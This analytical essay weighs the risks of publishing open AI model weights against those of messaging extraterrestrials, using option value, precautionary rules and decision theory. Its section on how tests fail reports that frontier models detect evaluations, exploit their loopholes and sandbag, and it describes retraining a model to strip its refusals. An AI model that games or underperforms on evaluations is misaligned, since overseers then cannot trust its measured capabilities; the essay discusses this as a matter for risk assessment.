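It doesn't follow that releasing such a model adds little risk, because the argument is about which danger to deal with first. Somebody mainly worried about ordinary criminals or biological weapons would set different priorities. Zaitsev argues similarly about radar when he questions why anyone worries about a smaller source of danger when a larger one exists. In both cases the larger danger may deserve more attention, but that doesn't reduce the smaller one.

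The two dangers are also connected, because closed companies usually develop a capability first and open developers reach the same level some months later. If closed companies stopped advancing the frontier, open models would probably catch up and then have less to copy. A pause at the frontier would therefore limit what open releases could add, but a ban on open weights would do little to slow the frontier.

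### Six months in six small steps

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose a dangerous capability would become available to everyone in two years if nobody released anything. A developer decides that bringing the date forward by one month is acceptable and publishes its model. Another developer compares its model with what is now available, makes the same decision, and brings the date forward by another month. After six such releases the capability arrives six months early, although no single release made more than a month's difference.

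Each developer has correctly answered the question about its own release, but measuring the combined effect of open releases requires comparing the present with a world in which none of the six models came out. Six months would matter a great deal in hacking, where AISI values the gap between open and closed models because it gives defenders with the best closed models time to prepare. If open releases shortened a gap of four to seven months by six months, at most one month would remain.

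Tse and colleagues recognize that small increases in risk can add up, and advise developers to review periodically whether to change the release threshold. These reviews need a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with open models at the beginning of 2026, because comparing each release only with the one before would miss the accumulated risk. Benefits and improvements in defense also accumulate, so losing a month may matter less later than it does now.

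The baseline is also a problem when several developers are about to release similar models. If two publish equally capable models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference because people could have used the other model, even though the two releases together may have made a large difference.

Hedlin makes a related argument for American open-weight models. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, and they will keep spreading to other countries whatever American companies do, so Hedlin would rather the United States developed safer alternatives. This is a good reason to release a model that is no more dangerous than those already available. It doesn't justify releasing a model that would be the most capable open one, because nobody else offers an equally capable open model yet.

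Each METI message does much less than each weight release to change what recipients could learn anyway. A signal that passes one star doesn't inform anyone at other stars, and a civilization that starts listening a year after it passes has missed it. Even a hundred weak messages wouldn't make a powerful beacon redundant. Published weights stay available to people who arrive later, so each release reduces what the next one adds, and developers can use that to justify going a little further. Billingham and Benford treat leakage as adding to the risk from METI rather than excusing it, and want international discussions to cover both.

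## Can anything be learned by waiting?

Someone who can't tell how much danger sending a message or releasing a model would add could wait and find out more. Waiting is especially attractive when the act can't be undone, because they can still go ahead later.

Two economics papers made this argument precise. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that an efficient policy will often restrict activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

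Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea for a piece of land that somebody can develop now or later. In simplified notation, what the owner gains by learning before choosing is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the payoffs from developing the land and preserving it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the owner's average payoff if they learn A and B before picking the better option, and the second is their average payoff if they pick whichever is better on average without learning them. Economists call the difference quasi-option value. It is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn.

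The gain from waiting comes entirely from learning. If nobody can resolve the uncertainty, "there is nothing to be gained by delay", as OECD's *Quasi-option value* puts it.

The original results cover all-or-nothing choices. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that these results mostly extend to choices of degree, which other economists had doubted. Publishing a particular set of weights is all or nothing, while a METI sender can choose how powerful a signal to send and how often to repeat it. The theory therefore fits weights slightly better, though it applies to both.

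### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that releasing a model would do good worth 30 units and a 20% chance that it would do harm worth 100. Releasing now is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100, or +4 on average. Never releasing is worth 0, so a developer who has to decide today should release the model.

Now suppose the developer can wait at a cost of 5 and run a test. The test catches a fraction q of the harmful cases and never raises a false alarm. The developer releases the model unless it fails, so waiting is worth

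0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 100 − 5 = 20q − 1

This is more than 4 only if q is above 0.25. A test can therefore justify the delay even if it misses most of the harmful cases, as long as it catches more than a quarter of them.

| Share of harmful cases caught (q) | Value of waiting | Chance of harm from a model that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20% |
| 0.25 | +4 | 16% |
| 0.5 | +9 | 11% |
| 0.9 | +17 | 2% |

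In this example, a test that catches half of the harmful cases is well worth running, but a model that passes it still has an 11% chance of doing serious harm (last column).

False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the test also fails 10% of the harmless models, the developer loses some good releases, and q has to exceed 0.37.

Waiting can also be worthwhile without any test if other people use the time to prepare. If programmers fix enough software flaws during a delay to cut the harm by a fraction r, releasing afterward is worth 20r − 1, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the harm by more than a quarter.

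The answer depends heavily on the starting estimates. If the chance of harm is 25% rather than 20%, releasing now is worth −2.5, and the developer should hold the model back unless a test gives a reason to release it. If the harm is 1,000 units rather than 100, testing is worthwhile only if the test catches more than 90% of the harmful cases, because models that pass a weaker test are still too dangerous to release. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests that reached a similar conclusion. Quasi-option value favored more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forests' value right.

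### A proof that nobody can find out

One argument would make q zero for METI. In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), Jacob Haqq-Misra argues that whether contact with extraterrestrials would bring humanity net benefit or net harm is undecidable, so nobody can justify a moratorium as a way to learn the answer before sending.

In the theory of computation, a problem is undecidable if no program can give the right yes-or-no answer to every instance of it. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. People can often answer this for a particular program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method works for all of them.

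Haqq-Misra's proof has four steps:

1. Assume that some machine can settle the METI question. It takes in all the available evidence, such as astronomical observations and theories about societies, and moves to one state if contact would be good and another if it would be bad. If the evidence is insufficient, it stays where it started.
2. Build a second machine that watches the first and halts if, and only if, the first reaches an answer.
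3. Asking whether the first machine will settle the METI question is now the same as asking whether the second machine will halt.
4. The halting problem is undecidable, so the METI question must be undecidable too, which contradicts the assumption in step 1.

The mistake is in the last step. Haqq-Misra turns the METI problem into a halting problem, which shows that anyone who could solve the halting problem could also solve the METI problem. To prove undecidability, he would have to show the converse, that anyone who could solve the METI problem could also solve the halting problem.

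The same reasoning would prove that nobody can tell whether a number is even. It is easy to write a program that halts if its input is even and runs forever if it is odd. Asking whether 14 is even then becomes asking whether that program halts on 14, but the question is no harder to answer than before. *More Reduction Examples*, a set of Rose-Hulman lecture slides for computer science students, says this backward reduction "proves nothing" and lists it as the most common mistake in such proofs.

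Undecidability also doesn't apply to whether contact would help or harm humanity, because it is a property of infinite sets of questions and this is a single question. If the question has a definite answer, then either a one-line program that prints "help" or one that prints "harm" answers it correctly. We don't know which program is correct because we lack evidence about aliens, not because of any theorem about computers.

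The halting problem can be reduced to predicting the result of contact, although the paper doesn't do this. A civilization could respond to our message by running some program and attack us if the program ever stops. Anyone who could predict the result of contact with every civilization of this kind could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no method can correctly predict the result of contact with every imaginable civilization.

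But this would tell us very little about q. A test doesn't have to work for every imaginable civilization to be useful, and real ones are unlikely to decide how to treat others by using Turing's theorem. Programmers regularly face undecidable problems, and Boston University's *Theory of Computation* (2024) describes how they cope, partly by using rules of thumb that are right for most real programs. In the worked example, catching a little over a quarter of the harmful cases is enough.

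### Could anything short of contact shift the odds?

Haqq-Misra offers the proof as a formal version of an argument by the astronomer Alan Penny, who wrote in 2012 that METI might be very good or very bad for humanity and that nobody could tell which before detecting extraterrestrials. Penny's claim doesn't depend on the proof and is much more plausible. Telescopes can't observe aliens' motives, and people have argued about alien psychology for decades without settling anything.

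If anything, the claim overstates how much we would learn from detecting a signal. A signal would show that somebody exists and can build a transmitter, but not whether they are hostile, because a hostile sender could also send a friendly greeting. Learning much about them might take a long exchange, and by then they would know about us.

However, waiting can be useful without settling the question, if it produces evidence that moves the odds far enough to change the decision. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* treats inconclusive evidence as relevant when it cites the lack of replies to past messages in support of a neutral policy, under which people assume that contact would be neither good nor bad on balance. The lack of replies is very weak evidence, since the nearest star that the Evpatoria messages targeted is about 33 light years away, and even a prompt reply from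 there couldn't arrive until the 2060s. But if silence can count as evidence at all, people can learn something relevant to the decision without contact.

Astronomers are still collecting evidence of other kinds. Cepelewicz reports in *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* that people on both sides of the debate see rapid technical progress, including the discovery of thousands of planets around other stars, larger telescopes and ways to study the chemistry of distant atmospheres. These advances mostly help astronomers estimate how common life is. If planets with life turned out to be extremely rare, there would be less reason for either hope or fear about METI.

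A few possible discoveries would be evidence about extraterrestrials' motives. Signals passing between two distant civilizations would suggest that at least some neighbors can communicate without destroying each other. Traces of a civilization spreading from star to star, or of several that went silent soon after they began transmitting, would be more worrying. Nobody has found any such evidence, but observations could in principle favor one side of the debate over messaging.

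Such a discovery may not come within a reasonable time. Billingham and Benford cite the astronomer Jill Tarter's comparison of the searches so far to 1.6 cups of water out of all the world's oceans. They argue for patience because nearly everything remains to be searched. But by the same comparison, another ten years of searching might cover only a few more cups.

Silence is hard to interpret too. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* (2012) explores the possibility that other civilizations are listening, as we are, but not broadcasting detectably. A search that finds nothing can't easily distinguish this from an empty galaxy. Radio searches would also be worst at finding the civilizations that METI's critics fear most, since in a "dark forest" the dangerous ones hide. So q is probably small for these searches, though not zero.

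A small q might still justify a short delay, because an effective METI program would have to transmit for centuries and would lose almost nothing by starting ten years later. If the loss from waiting in the worked example were 0.2 units instead of 5, waiting would be worthwhile as soon as q exceeded 0.01. But the same argument will apply ten years later, and ten years after that. After fifty such delays, the total loss would be 10 units, and the searches would need to have caught more than half of the harmful cases to justify it.

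Waiting could also improve METI without making it safer. Haqq-Misra expects new space telescopes to produce a much better list of target planets in the coming decades, which would make transmission cheaper. Even someone who accepts his proof therefore has a reason to delay.

Some people would wait for humanity to change instead, because they think we aren't yet morally mature enough for contact. Haqq-Misra replies that maturing would take at least hundreds of years, and asks why anyone with this view would search for extraterrestrials now. One answer is that a search might reveal a threat, which we would want to know about whether or not we planned to reply.

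### What a test can find

A developer can study a model's weights for as long as it likes before releasing them. This is the largest difference between the two cases, because much of a developer's uncertainty is about the model itself, whereas METI senders are uncertain mainly about the recipients, whom they can't study.

Zhang describes three main kinds of test for dangerous abilities. In automated assessments, a computer gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to help with something dangerous. Human uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task when they have the model. These trials come closest to measuring marginal risk, because they compare people who have the model with people who don't.

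These tests can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide. After OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible, the model could answer questions about creating biological threats that it had previously refused. It already had those abilities, or most of what it needed to acquire them, before the retraining. OpenAI had also set a danger threshold in advance, so a worse result could have stopped the release.

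Tests have also changed decisions. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of concerns about hacking. Anthropic doesn't publish weights, but a developer that does could act on the same kind of result. This shows that q is above zero for AI models, at least for abilities that testers know to look for.

It is much harder to say whether q is above 0.25, or whatever the threshold is for a particular release. Measuring q directly would take a large collection of models known to be harmful, which nobody has. A partial substitute would be to train some models with hidden dangerous abilities, give them to testers who don't know which models those are, and count how many the testers find. But the result would apply only to the kinds of abilities somebody had thought to hide.

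Running several tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests that each catch 25% of the harmful cases will together catch about 44%. If both miss the same cases, for example because neither involves retraining the model, the second adds nothing.

### How tests fail

Ordinary testing, in which people send a model requests and read its answers, shows only the minimum it can do. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to simulate tampering before release and give auditors full access. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. If so, testing only the safeguarded version will become more misleading over time.

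Models can also behave differently because they are being tested. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), an update to earlier guidance, expanded the coverage of sandbagging in tests for hazardous abilities. As with a civilization that hides, the most worrying cases could be the ones a test is most likely to miss.

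The developers with the most testing experience are becoming less confident that they can rule out danger. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that even after extensive evaluation it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearing the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with its existing methods. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canadian legislators that tests can show danger but not safety, and that no amount of investment was likely to fix this in the foreseeable future.

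Testing is still useful, because q measures how often a test finds danger, not how often it proves safety. But if the tests are known to be weak, a pass should lower the estimated risk only a little, and a developer that thought release was a bad idea before testing should usually still think so afterward.

Test results also go out of date before release. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they change the training data, the later stages of training, the architecture, the tools the model can use or the way they release it. Moving from hosted access to published weights is one such change. If a model was safe enough to host because filters blocked the worst requests, its tests don't show what happens when users run it without the filters. Tests before release also can't cover abilities that users add later with tools that don't exist yet.

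### Releasing in stages

A developer can also learn by releasing a model gradually. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

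GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the fears about it now look exaggerated. But its staged release is still interesting because each stage was irreversible. OpenAI accepted the risk of releasing a weaker model to learn about a stronger one, and it gave researchers nine months to study the text these models produced. But OpenAI couldn't stop others from building similar models. In August 2019, two recent graduates published one about the same size as the full GPT-2, so withholding the original already offered less protection.

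A more common approach now is to host a model first and publish its weights later. The developer can then learn about the model itself rather than a smaller relative, and can still stop if something goes wrong. The updated guidance by Barrett and colleagues for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, includes "structured access or staged release" among the precautions developers should consider. It also recommends that developers set limits on acceptable risk and check them before each major decision to go ahead. The guidance is voluntary and covers general-purpose models of every kind.

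Tse and colleagues are more specific about open weights, sorting models into three zones by the risk that remains after precautions. A developer can publish a model in the green zone but should withhold one in the red zone until it passes a new evaluation. Staging matters in the yellow zone, where the options include giving vetted researchers access and hosting the model while evaluating whether to publish its weights.

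The framework's example is GLM-5.3, which went first to security partners in controlled settings, then to a wider group through hosted access, and finally to everyone as published weights. Z.ai, the model's developer, helped write the framework, so the company is citing its own conduct as good practice. The delay lasted about two weeks, so it could reveal security problems that specialists find quickly, but not much about how the public would misuse the model over several months.

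Hosting a model can show a developer what people ask for, which requests get past the filters and how often people try. It reveals less about what they would do in private, because anyone planning a serious crime has reason to avoid a service that keeps records, particularly if the weights will be released in two weeks. Little misuse during hosted access could therefore mean that few people want to misuse the model, or that those who do are waiting for the weights.

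Developers of open models can also learn from other companies' closed models. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at how people abuse comparable closed systems to infer how they might misuse a downloadable one. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by several months, so this evidence may already exist when a developer decides whether to release. If an open model would be the first model, open or closed, to reach some level of ability, its developer has no such evidence and has more to gain by waiting.

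### A clean record

The other main source of evidence is the history of earlier releases. Thousands of open-weight models are already public, and none is known to have caused a catastrophe. Defenders of open release can reasonably count this in their favor, but it might prove little, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose 100 comparable models had been released without a disaster. The chance of disaster per release could still be almost 3%, because at that rate 100 releases would all avoid disaster about one time in 20. With only ten comparable releases, a clean record would happen about 11% of the time even if the chance of disaster were 20%, as in the worked example.

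These figures assume that any harm would have been discovered. An attacker who used an open model has no reason to say so, and developers can't watch what people do with downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to watermark a model's output, or to put fingerprints in its weights that would identify modified versions, but both are harder to preserve in open models than in hosted ones. If only one serious harm in ten were ever traced to a model, 100 releases with no known serious harm would be compatible with a risk of nearly 30% per release.

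Harm can also take time to appear. A criminal can use a new hacking tool within days, but somebody planning a biological attack might need years to learn techniques and get materials. The two-week delay for GLM-5.3, or even the nine months for GPT-2, would end long before such an attack could happen. Waiting for such harm to appear is probably too slow to help with that model, although it might help with later ones.

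The biggest weakness is the word "comparable". If a task needs ten difficult steps and every earlier model could complete only six, those models' perfect safety record on that task would be no evidence about the first model that can complete all ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach its level of skill on simulated networks, so for attacks that need that level, the record of open release began when Moonshot published the weights.

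Developers can learn more from earlier releases about how people will treat a new model than about what the model will be able to do. They have seen how quickly users copy a model, how soon someone removes its safeguards and how rarely takedowns work. These patterns depend little on the model's capability, so developers can expect them to recur with the next release. METI senders have no similar evidence, because no one has ever seen a recipient do anything with a message.

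If a weak model has already helped people do serious harm, a stronger one with the same abilities and no better safeguards will probably help them too. People already use modified open-weight image models to make synthetic child sexual abuse material, so a developer about to publish a better image model doesn't need to wait to learn that some recipients will try to do the same with it. But if a weak model has proved harmless, that is little evidence that its successors will be.

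## Does precaution forbid sending if silence also has costs?

If nobody can find out in time whether an act is safe, people still need a way to decide. Many critics of METI appeal to precaution. A precautionary principle is a rule for avoiding acts that might be catastrophic, even when nobody has proved the harm. There are many versions.

Governments at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further, calling for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and for its proponents to bear the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes both statements and surveys the versions philosophers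 have proposed since.

### The least bad worst case

The simplest version of the precautionary principle is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin only requires ranking the outcomes, so people can use it for METI, where nobody has reliable probabilities.

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

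Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

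*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture our intuitions about precaution better than a single rule does. But Gardiner's conditions are still useful for checking the assumptions behind maximin.

The condition that the probabilities be unknown fits METI about as well as it could fit anything. A developer releasing weights knows more, because it can test the model and look at what happened after earlier releases. It can be fairly confident that releasing a small model with no new capabilities won't cause a catastrophe. But for the first model able to help with a new kind of attack, its estimates might be little better than guesses.

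The worst outcome of messaging extraterrestrials, the destruction of humanity, is clearly unacceptable. The worst outcome of releasing weights depends on the model. Helping someone start a pandemic would be unacceptable, but a few more break-ins at badly defended companies probably wouldn't be in the same class. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below its threshold for serious biological danger even after deliberate retraining. If that was right, maximin wasn't a suitable rule for that release.

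Whether a threat is realistic is partly a matter of judgment. The philosopher David Resnik suggests considering factors such as coherence, analogy and precedent. Hostile aliens have analogies in human history but no precedent, and a hostile response to a message too weak for anyone to detect isn't credible. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that made nerve gas, is a precedent for people who want to kill large numbers of strangers. The threat from a model's recipients is therefore easier to take seriously, provided the model would help them.

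The condition about gains is the hardest to apply. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A critic of METI can say this about extinction. Otherwise, the condition depends on how much people value contact, and METI's advocates value it very highly.

For weights, the guaranteed minimum is what people would have without the release, including hosted models and existing open models. If the best of these is only a few months behind, a business that can't download the newest model loses fairly little. This makes maximin easier to justify for frontier releases. Defenders of open release use the same comparison to argue that a new model adds little danger, but when existing models reduce the danger a new one adds, they usually reduce the benefit it adds too.

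### Who has to prove what

Another kind of precaution shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to go ahead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have to meet some threshold of evidence, so a lot depends on where the threshold is. They don't have to prove absolute safety, which would be impossible for almost anything.

The sender of a weak message could meet a demanding burden of proof by calculating the signal's range and showing that even a very large telescope at the nearest star could not detect it. The operator of a powerful beacon would have to show that whoever hears it is likely to be harmless, and can gather almost no evidence of that without contact. In practice, shifting the burden of proof to senders would ban powerful beacons until somebody finds extraterrestrials by listening.

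Requiring developers to show that releasing a model's weights is safe might produce useful information. Alessandra Arcuri, a legal scholar, argues that proponents who have to show that something is safe have a reason to investigate, whereas "safe until proven otherwise" gives them a reason not to. A developer that tests its own model by retraining it to be dangerous spends money and may learn that release is unsafe. That might be why so few developers have reported a test like OpenAI's.

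The threshold also matters here because, if tests can show danger but not safety, requiring proof of safety would block every release, while requiring a serious attempt to find danger would not. Arcuri also discusses sharing the burden of proof, with opponents offering at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm. Critics of a particular model can often point to test results, but METI's critics have little except analogies.

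### Small chances of enormous loss

People who multiply each outcome by its probability already take unlikely disasters seriously. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone counts the same as eight certain deaths. But a one-in-a-billion chance that contact would save everyone counts the same as saving eight lives for certain. Whether this method favors METI depends on which of these two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either.

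Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. For a choice with two possible outcomes, the formula is

value = L + r(p) × (G − L)

L is the value of the bad outcome, G is the value of the good one, and p is the probability of the good one. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is simply p, the formula gives the ordinary average. A cautious person might use p², which reduces the weight on the good outcome.

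In the earlier example, a developer's model has an 80% chance of doing good worth 30 units and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 100. The ordinary average is +4, which favors release. With p², the value is −100 + 0.64 × 130, or about −17, so the developer should hold the model back.

A large enough benefit would reverse this, except under maximin. On the ordinary average, release is worthwhile if the benefit is above 25 units. For the cautious person, it has to be above 56 units.

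Buchak also argues that when we don't know how much risk other people would accept, we should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. She is writing about climate policy, but the argument probably also applies to METI and open release, which impose risks on people whose attitudes toward risk the sender or developer doesn't know. It doesn't automatically favor holding back, because silence and closed weights can also turn out badly, and those outcomes should get extra weight too.

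### The case against silence

Zaitsev's main objection to silence is that listening won't find extraterrestrials if they only listen too. In *The SETI Paradox*, he adds a factor to the Drake equation for the fraction of communicating civilizations that deliberately send messages. He estimates it from humanity, the only known example. A 2003 review listed 100 search programs totaling several years of observing time, but he counts only 37 hours of transmissions. If other civilizations behave as we do, the fraction is close to zero and there are almost no messages to detect.

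But even if only 1% of civilizations transmit, a galaxy with 10,000 of them, as Drake later estimated, would have 100 senders to find. Zaitsev's figures also show how one civilization divides its time, not how many civilizations send. Humanity, the only known civilization, has sent messages, although Zaitsev doesn't count it as a sender because it hasn't sent them regularly.

A civilization can also be detected without sending anything. Cortellesi therefore restates the paradox as the claim that searching is pointless only if every civilization suppresses all its detectable traces, including leakage, pollution and city lights. That is much less likely, so searchers have plenty to look for even if nobody transmits on purpose.

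Even the original paradox gives us only a weak reason to send. Our message would help others find us, but it wouldn't make them transmit unless they chose to reply. If civilizations in the same position probably reason alike, our decision to send would be evidence that others had decided the same, but it wouldn't have caused their decision.

Billingham and Benford also say that listening is better value than transmitting. For the same money, astronomers can search on a much larger scale than they can transmit, they don't have to wait for a reply, and some of the data is useful for other astronomy.

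METI's supporters hope contact will bring much more than a scientific result. Some imagine a conversation that would give us advanced knowledge, or an invitation to join what the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell called a galactic club. The benefits so far have all been on Earth. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) credits past messages mainly with raising awareness of SETI and notes that they have become staples of college courses. Haqq-Misra and colleagues add that a message could survive as a record of humanity after we are gone. But schools can discuss a weak message as easily as a strong one, so the educational benefits don't justify a powerful beacon.

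*Rationale for METI* (Zaitsev 2011) repeats Zaitsev's worry about asteroid radar, which a ban on messages alone wouldn't affect. It also argues that a civilization forced into isolation would probably die out from apathy. No evidence supports this argument. Humanity had spent only 37 hours sending messages by Zaitsev's own count, and it showed no sign of dying out from apathy.

Alan Penny's argument is harder to dismiss. As *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* summarizes it, METI could be beneficial or harmful on an existential scale. If so, silence could be fatal, for example if older civilizations could have warned us about a danger that destroys most young ones. But a warning from 50 light years away would arrive at least a century after we sent our message, so it could only help against a danger that took longer than that to destroy us.

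The same paper cites Adam Korbitz, a lawyer who has also questioned how far the precautionary principle can support a moratorium. He objects that people who apply it to METI tend to concentrate on hostile aliens and overlook what they would lose by staying silent if the aliens were friendly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection that every course of action carries some risk to health, safety or the environment, so a principle that forbids all such risks forbids everything, including doing nothing.

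Defenders of precaution reply that most versions of it apply only to severe dangers, and that acting and not acting are rarely equally dangerous. This reply works well for asbestos but less well for METI if Penny is right, because sending and staying silent could then both lead to extinction, and nobody can tell which is more likely to do so.

Cortellesi argues that consistent critics of METI would have to accept absurd policies. To hide from aliens, they would also have to dim the cities, clean up every detectable pollutant, and perhaps smother the plants whose chlorophyll reveals life or release gases that disguise it. Critics can reply with the philosopher Daniel Steel's requirement that the precautionary principle not forbid the precaution it recommends. This requirement rules out destroying the biosphere but allows leaving a transmitter off, unless silence itself could be fatal.

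### Assuming harm, benefit or neither

Jacob Haqq-Misra thinks nobody can settle whether contact would be good or bad, so he sets out three assumptions that people could act on anyway. Under *precautionary malevolence*, they assume contact would probably do net harm, so they don't transmit until a search has found extraterrestrials. Under *assumed benevolence*, they assume it would probably do net good, so they transmit when the likely benefits justify the cost. Under *preliminary neutrality*, they assume it would do neither.

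If the expected benefits and harms of METI cancel out, only its cost remains. Governments then have little reason to pay for it, but nobody has a reason to stop a private enthusiast from funding it. Searching and sending both continue until one succeeds, and then all sending stops for a global discussion.

Haqq-Misra's neutral assumption, that the average value of sending is zero, is a much stronger claim than admitting ignorance. An average of zero also doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose sending has an even chance of a 1,000-unit benefit or a 1,000-unit harm. The average is zero, but Buchak's formula with p² gives −1,000 + 0.25 × 2,000, or −500. A cautious person could therefore accept the neutral assumption and still object strongly to sending.

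Governments could treat open weights similarly, allowing releases until one causes a catastrophe and then suspending all further releases. That is a worse idea for weights than for METI. METI operators who discover extraterrestrials can at least switch off the transmitter while people decide what to do, whereas people would go on using the model that caused the catastrophe. Developers also have less need to assume that a release will be harmful, beneficial or neither, because they can test the model first.

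### What closed weights cost

The downsides of keeping weights closed are easier to observe than the downsides of not messaging extraterrestrials. But hosted access and existing open models already provide some of the benefits of open weights, so only the remaining benefits count against withholding a new model's weights.

Some research needs direct access to a model's weights, but not always to those of the newest frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues studied data filtering with small models. When a study does need a frontier model, the developer can give vetted researchers access without publishing the weights. Researchers without good connections would probably lose the most, because somebody has to choose whom to vet.

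Open weights also reduce prices, because any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model. The closed model in AISI's cost comparison was about 70 times as expensive per run as DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but even part of that saving could help a school or startup. If the next open model were never released, the older ones would still be cheap, but their users would miss out on the improvement, and companies selling closed models would face less pressure on the prices of their best models.

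The June 2026 shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the clearest evidence that open weights make countries more independent. A foreign hospital or ministry that depended on those models could do nothing about the shutdown, whereas a model on its own computers would have kept working. This independence is only partial, because a country can keep a downloaded model indefinitely but still needs somebody to make the next one. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so a country that stops using American hosted models may end up depending on Chinese companies for upgrades.

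Open weights may also keep power from concentrating. If only a few companies have the best models, they can decide who uses them and for what, and they may gain great wealth and political influence. Publishing the weights gives everyone else a copy, but not the computing power to run millions of copies. Since most of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, power would probably stay quite concentrated even if every company published its models.

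### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined these trade-offs in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Openness about source code is the closest of these to publishing weights.

Bostrom expected the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good, since more people can use and build on the results. The longer-term effects are harder to judge. Openness helps rivals keep up with the leading developer, which makes it less likely that one group will monopolize advanced AI. But it makes the race tighter, and a developer with a small lead may lose it by adopting any safety measure that slows it down. Openness about safety techniques and goals looks better, because it can make everyone's systems safer without speeding up the race as much.

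The four-month lag that Epoch AI found between proprietary and open models gives a rough idea of the size of openness's two effects. If a company paused for six months to work on safety and open models kept improving at the same rate, anyone might be able to download a model as good as the company's by the end of the pause. The company also could not expect to be the only one offering a new ability for much longer than four months, although the leading companies' unreleased models may give them a larger advantage. People who want both to limit the leading companies' power and to slow those companies down therefore have partly conflicting goals.

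### Where the worst-case rule gives an answer

The table shows what each choice could lead to if the more serious fears on either side turn out to be right.

| Choice | If the fears about sending are right | If the fears about withholding are right |
|---|---|---|
| Send a powerful message | A hostile civilization destroys us | Contact brings help that we needed |
| Stay silent | The hostile civilization may never notice us | We miss the help and perhaps die out |
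| Publish a powerful model's weights | Somebody uses the model to kill many people | Benefits and power spread more widely |
| Keep the weights closed | The attacker has to manage with a weaker or monitored model | A few companies or governments gain lasting control |

If the worst result of silence is a missed conversation, maximin favors silence. If silence could also lead to extinction, sending and silence have the same worst outcome, and maximin favors neither. A stricter rule, which the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated, rules out any option with even a tiny chance of an outcome below some minimum. It would then rule out both sending and silence, leaving no permitted option.

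Hostile aliens and aliens who save us from extinction are both speculative, and the evidence doesn't favor either. Someone who finds hostile aliens more believable could use Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic to argue for silence. But for anyone who takes both scenarios seriously, maximin doesn't settle whether to send a powerful beacon.

For an ordinary open-weight model, maximin gives an answer, but a poor one. Suppose the model will do either harm worth 20 units or good worth 30, and withholding it is always worth 0. Maximin favors withholding because its worst outcome, 0, is better than the worst outcome of publishing, −20. A related rule, minimax regret, compares how much people could lose by making the wrong choice. Publishing a harmful model leaves them 20 units worse off than withholding it, while withholding a beneficial one leaves them 30 units worse off than publishing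 it. Minimax regret therefore favors publishing, which seems more sensible when the worst outcome is bad but tolerable.

For a model that could help someone kill many people, the answer depends on what the decision covers. If it covers only that model, releasing the weights could be enough for an attack, while withholding them is very unlikely to give anyone lasting control, because competitors and older open models would still exist. Only the danger from publishing is realistic, so maximin clearly favors keeping that model's weights closed.

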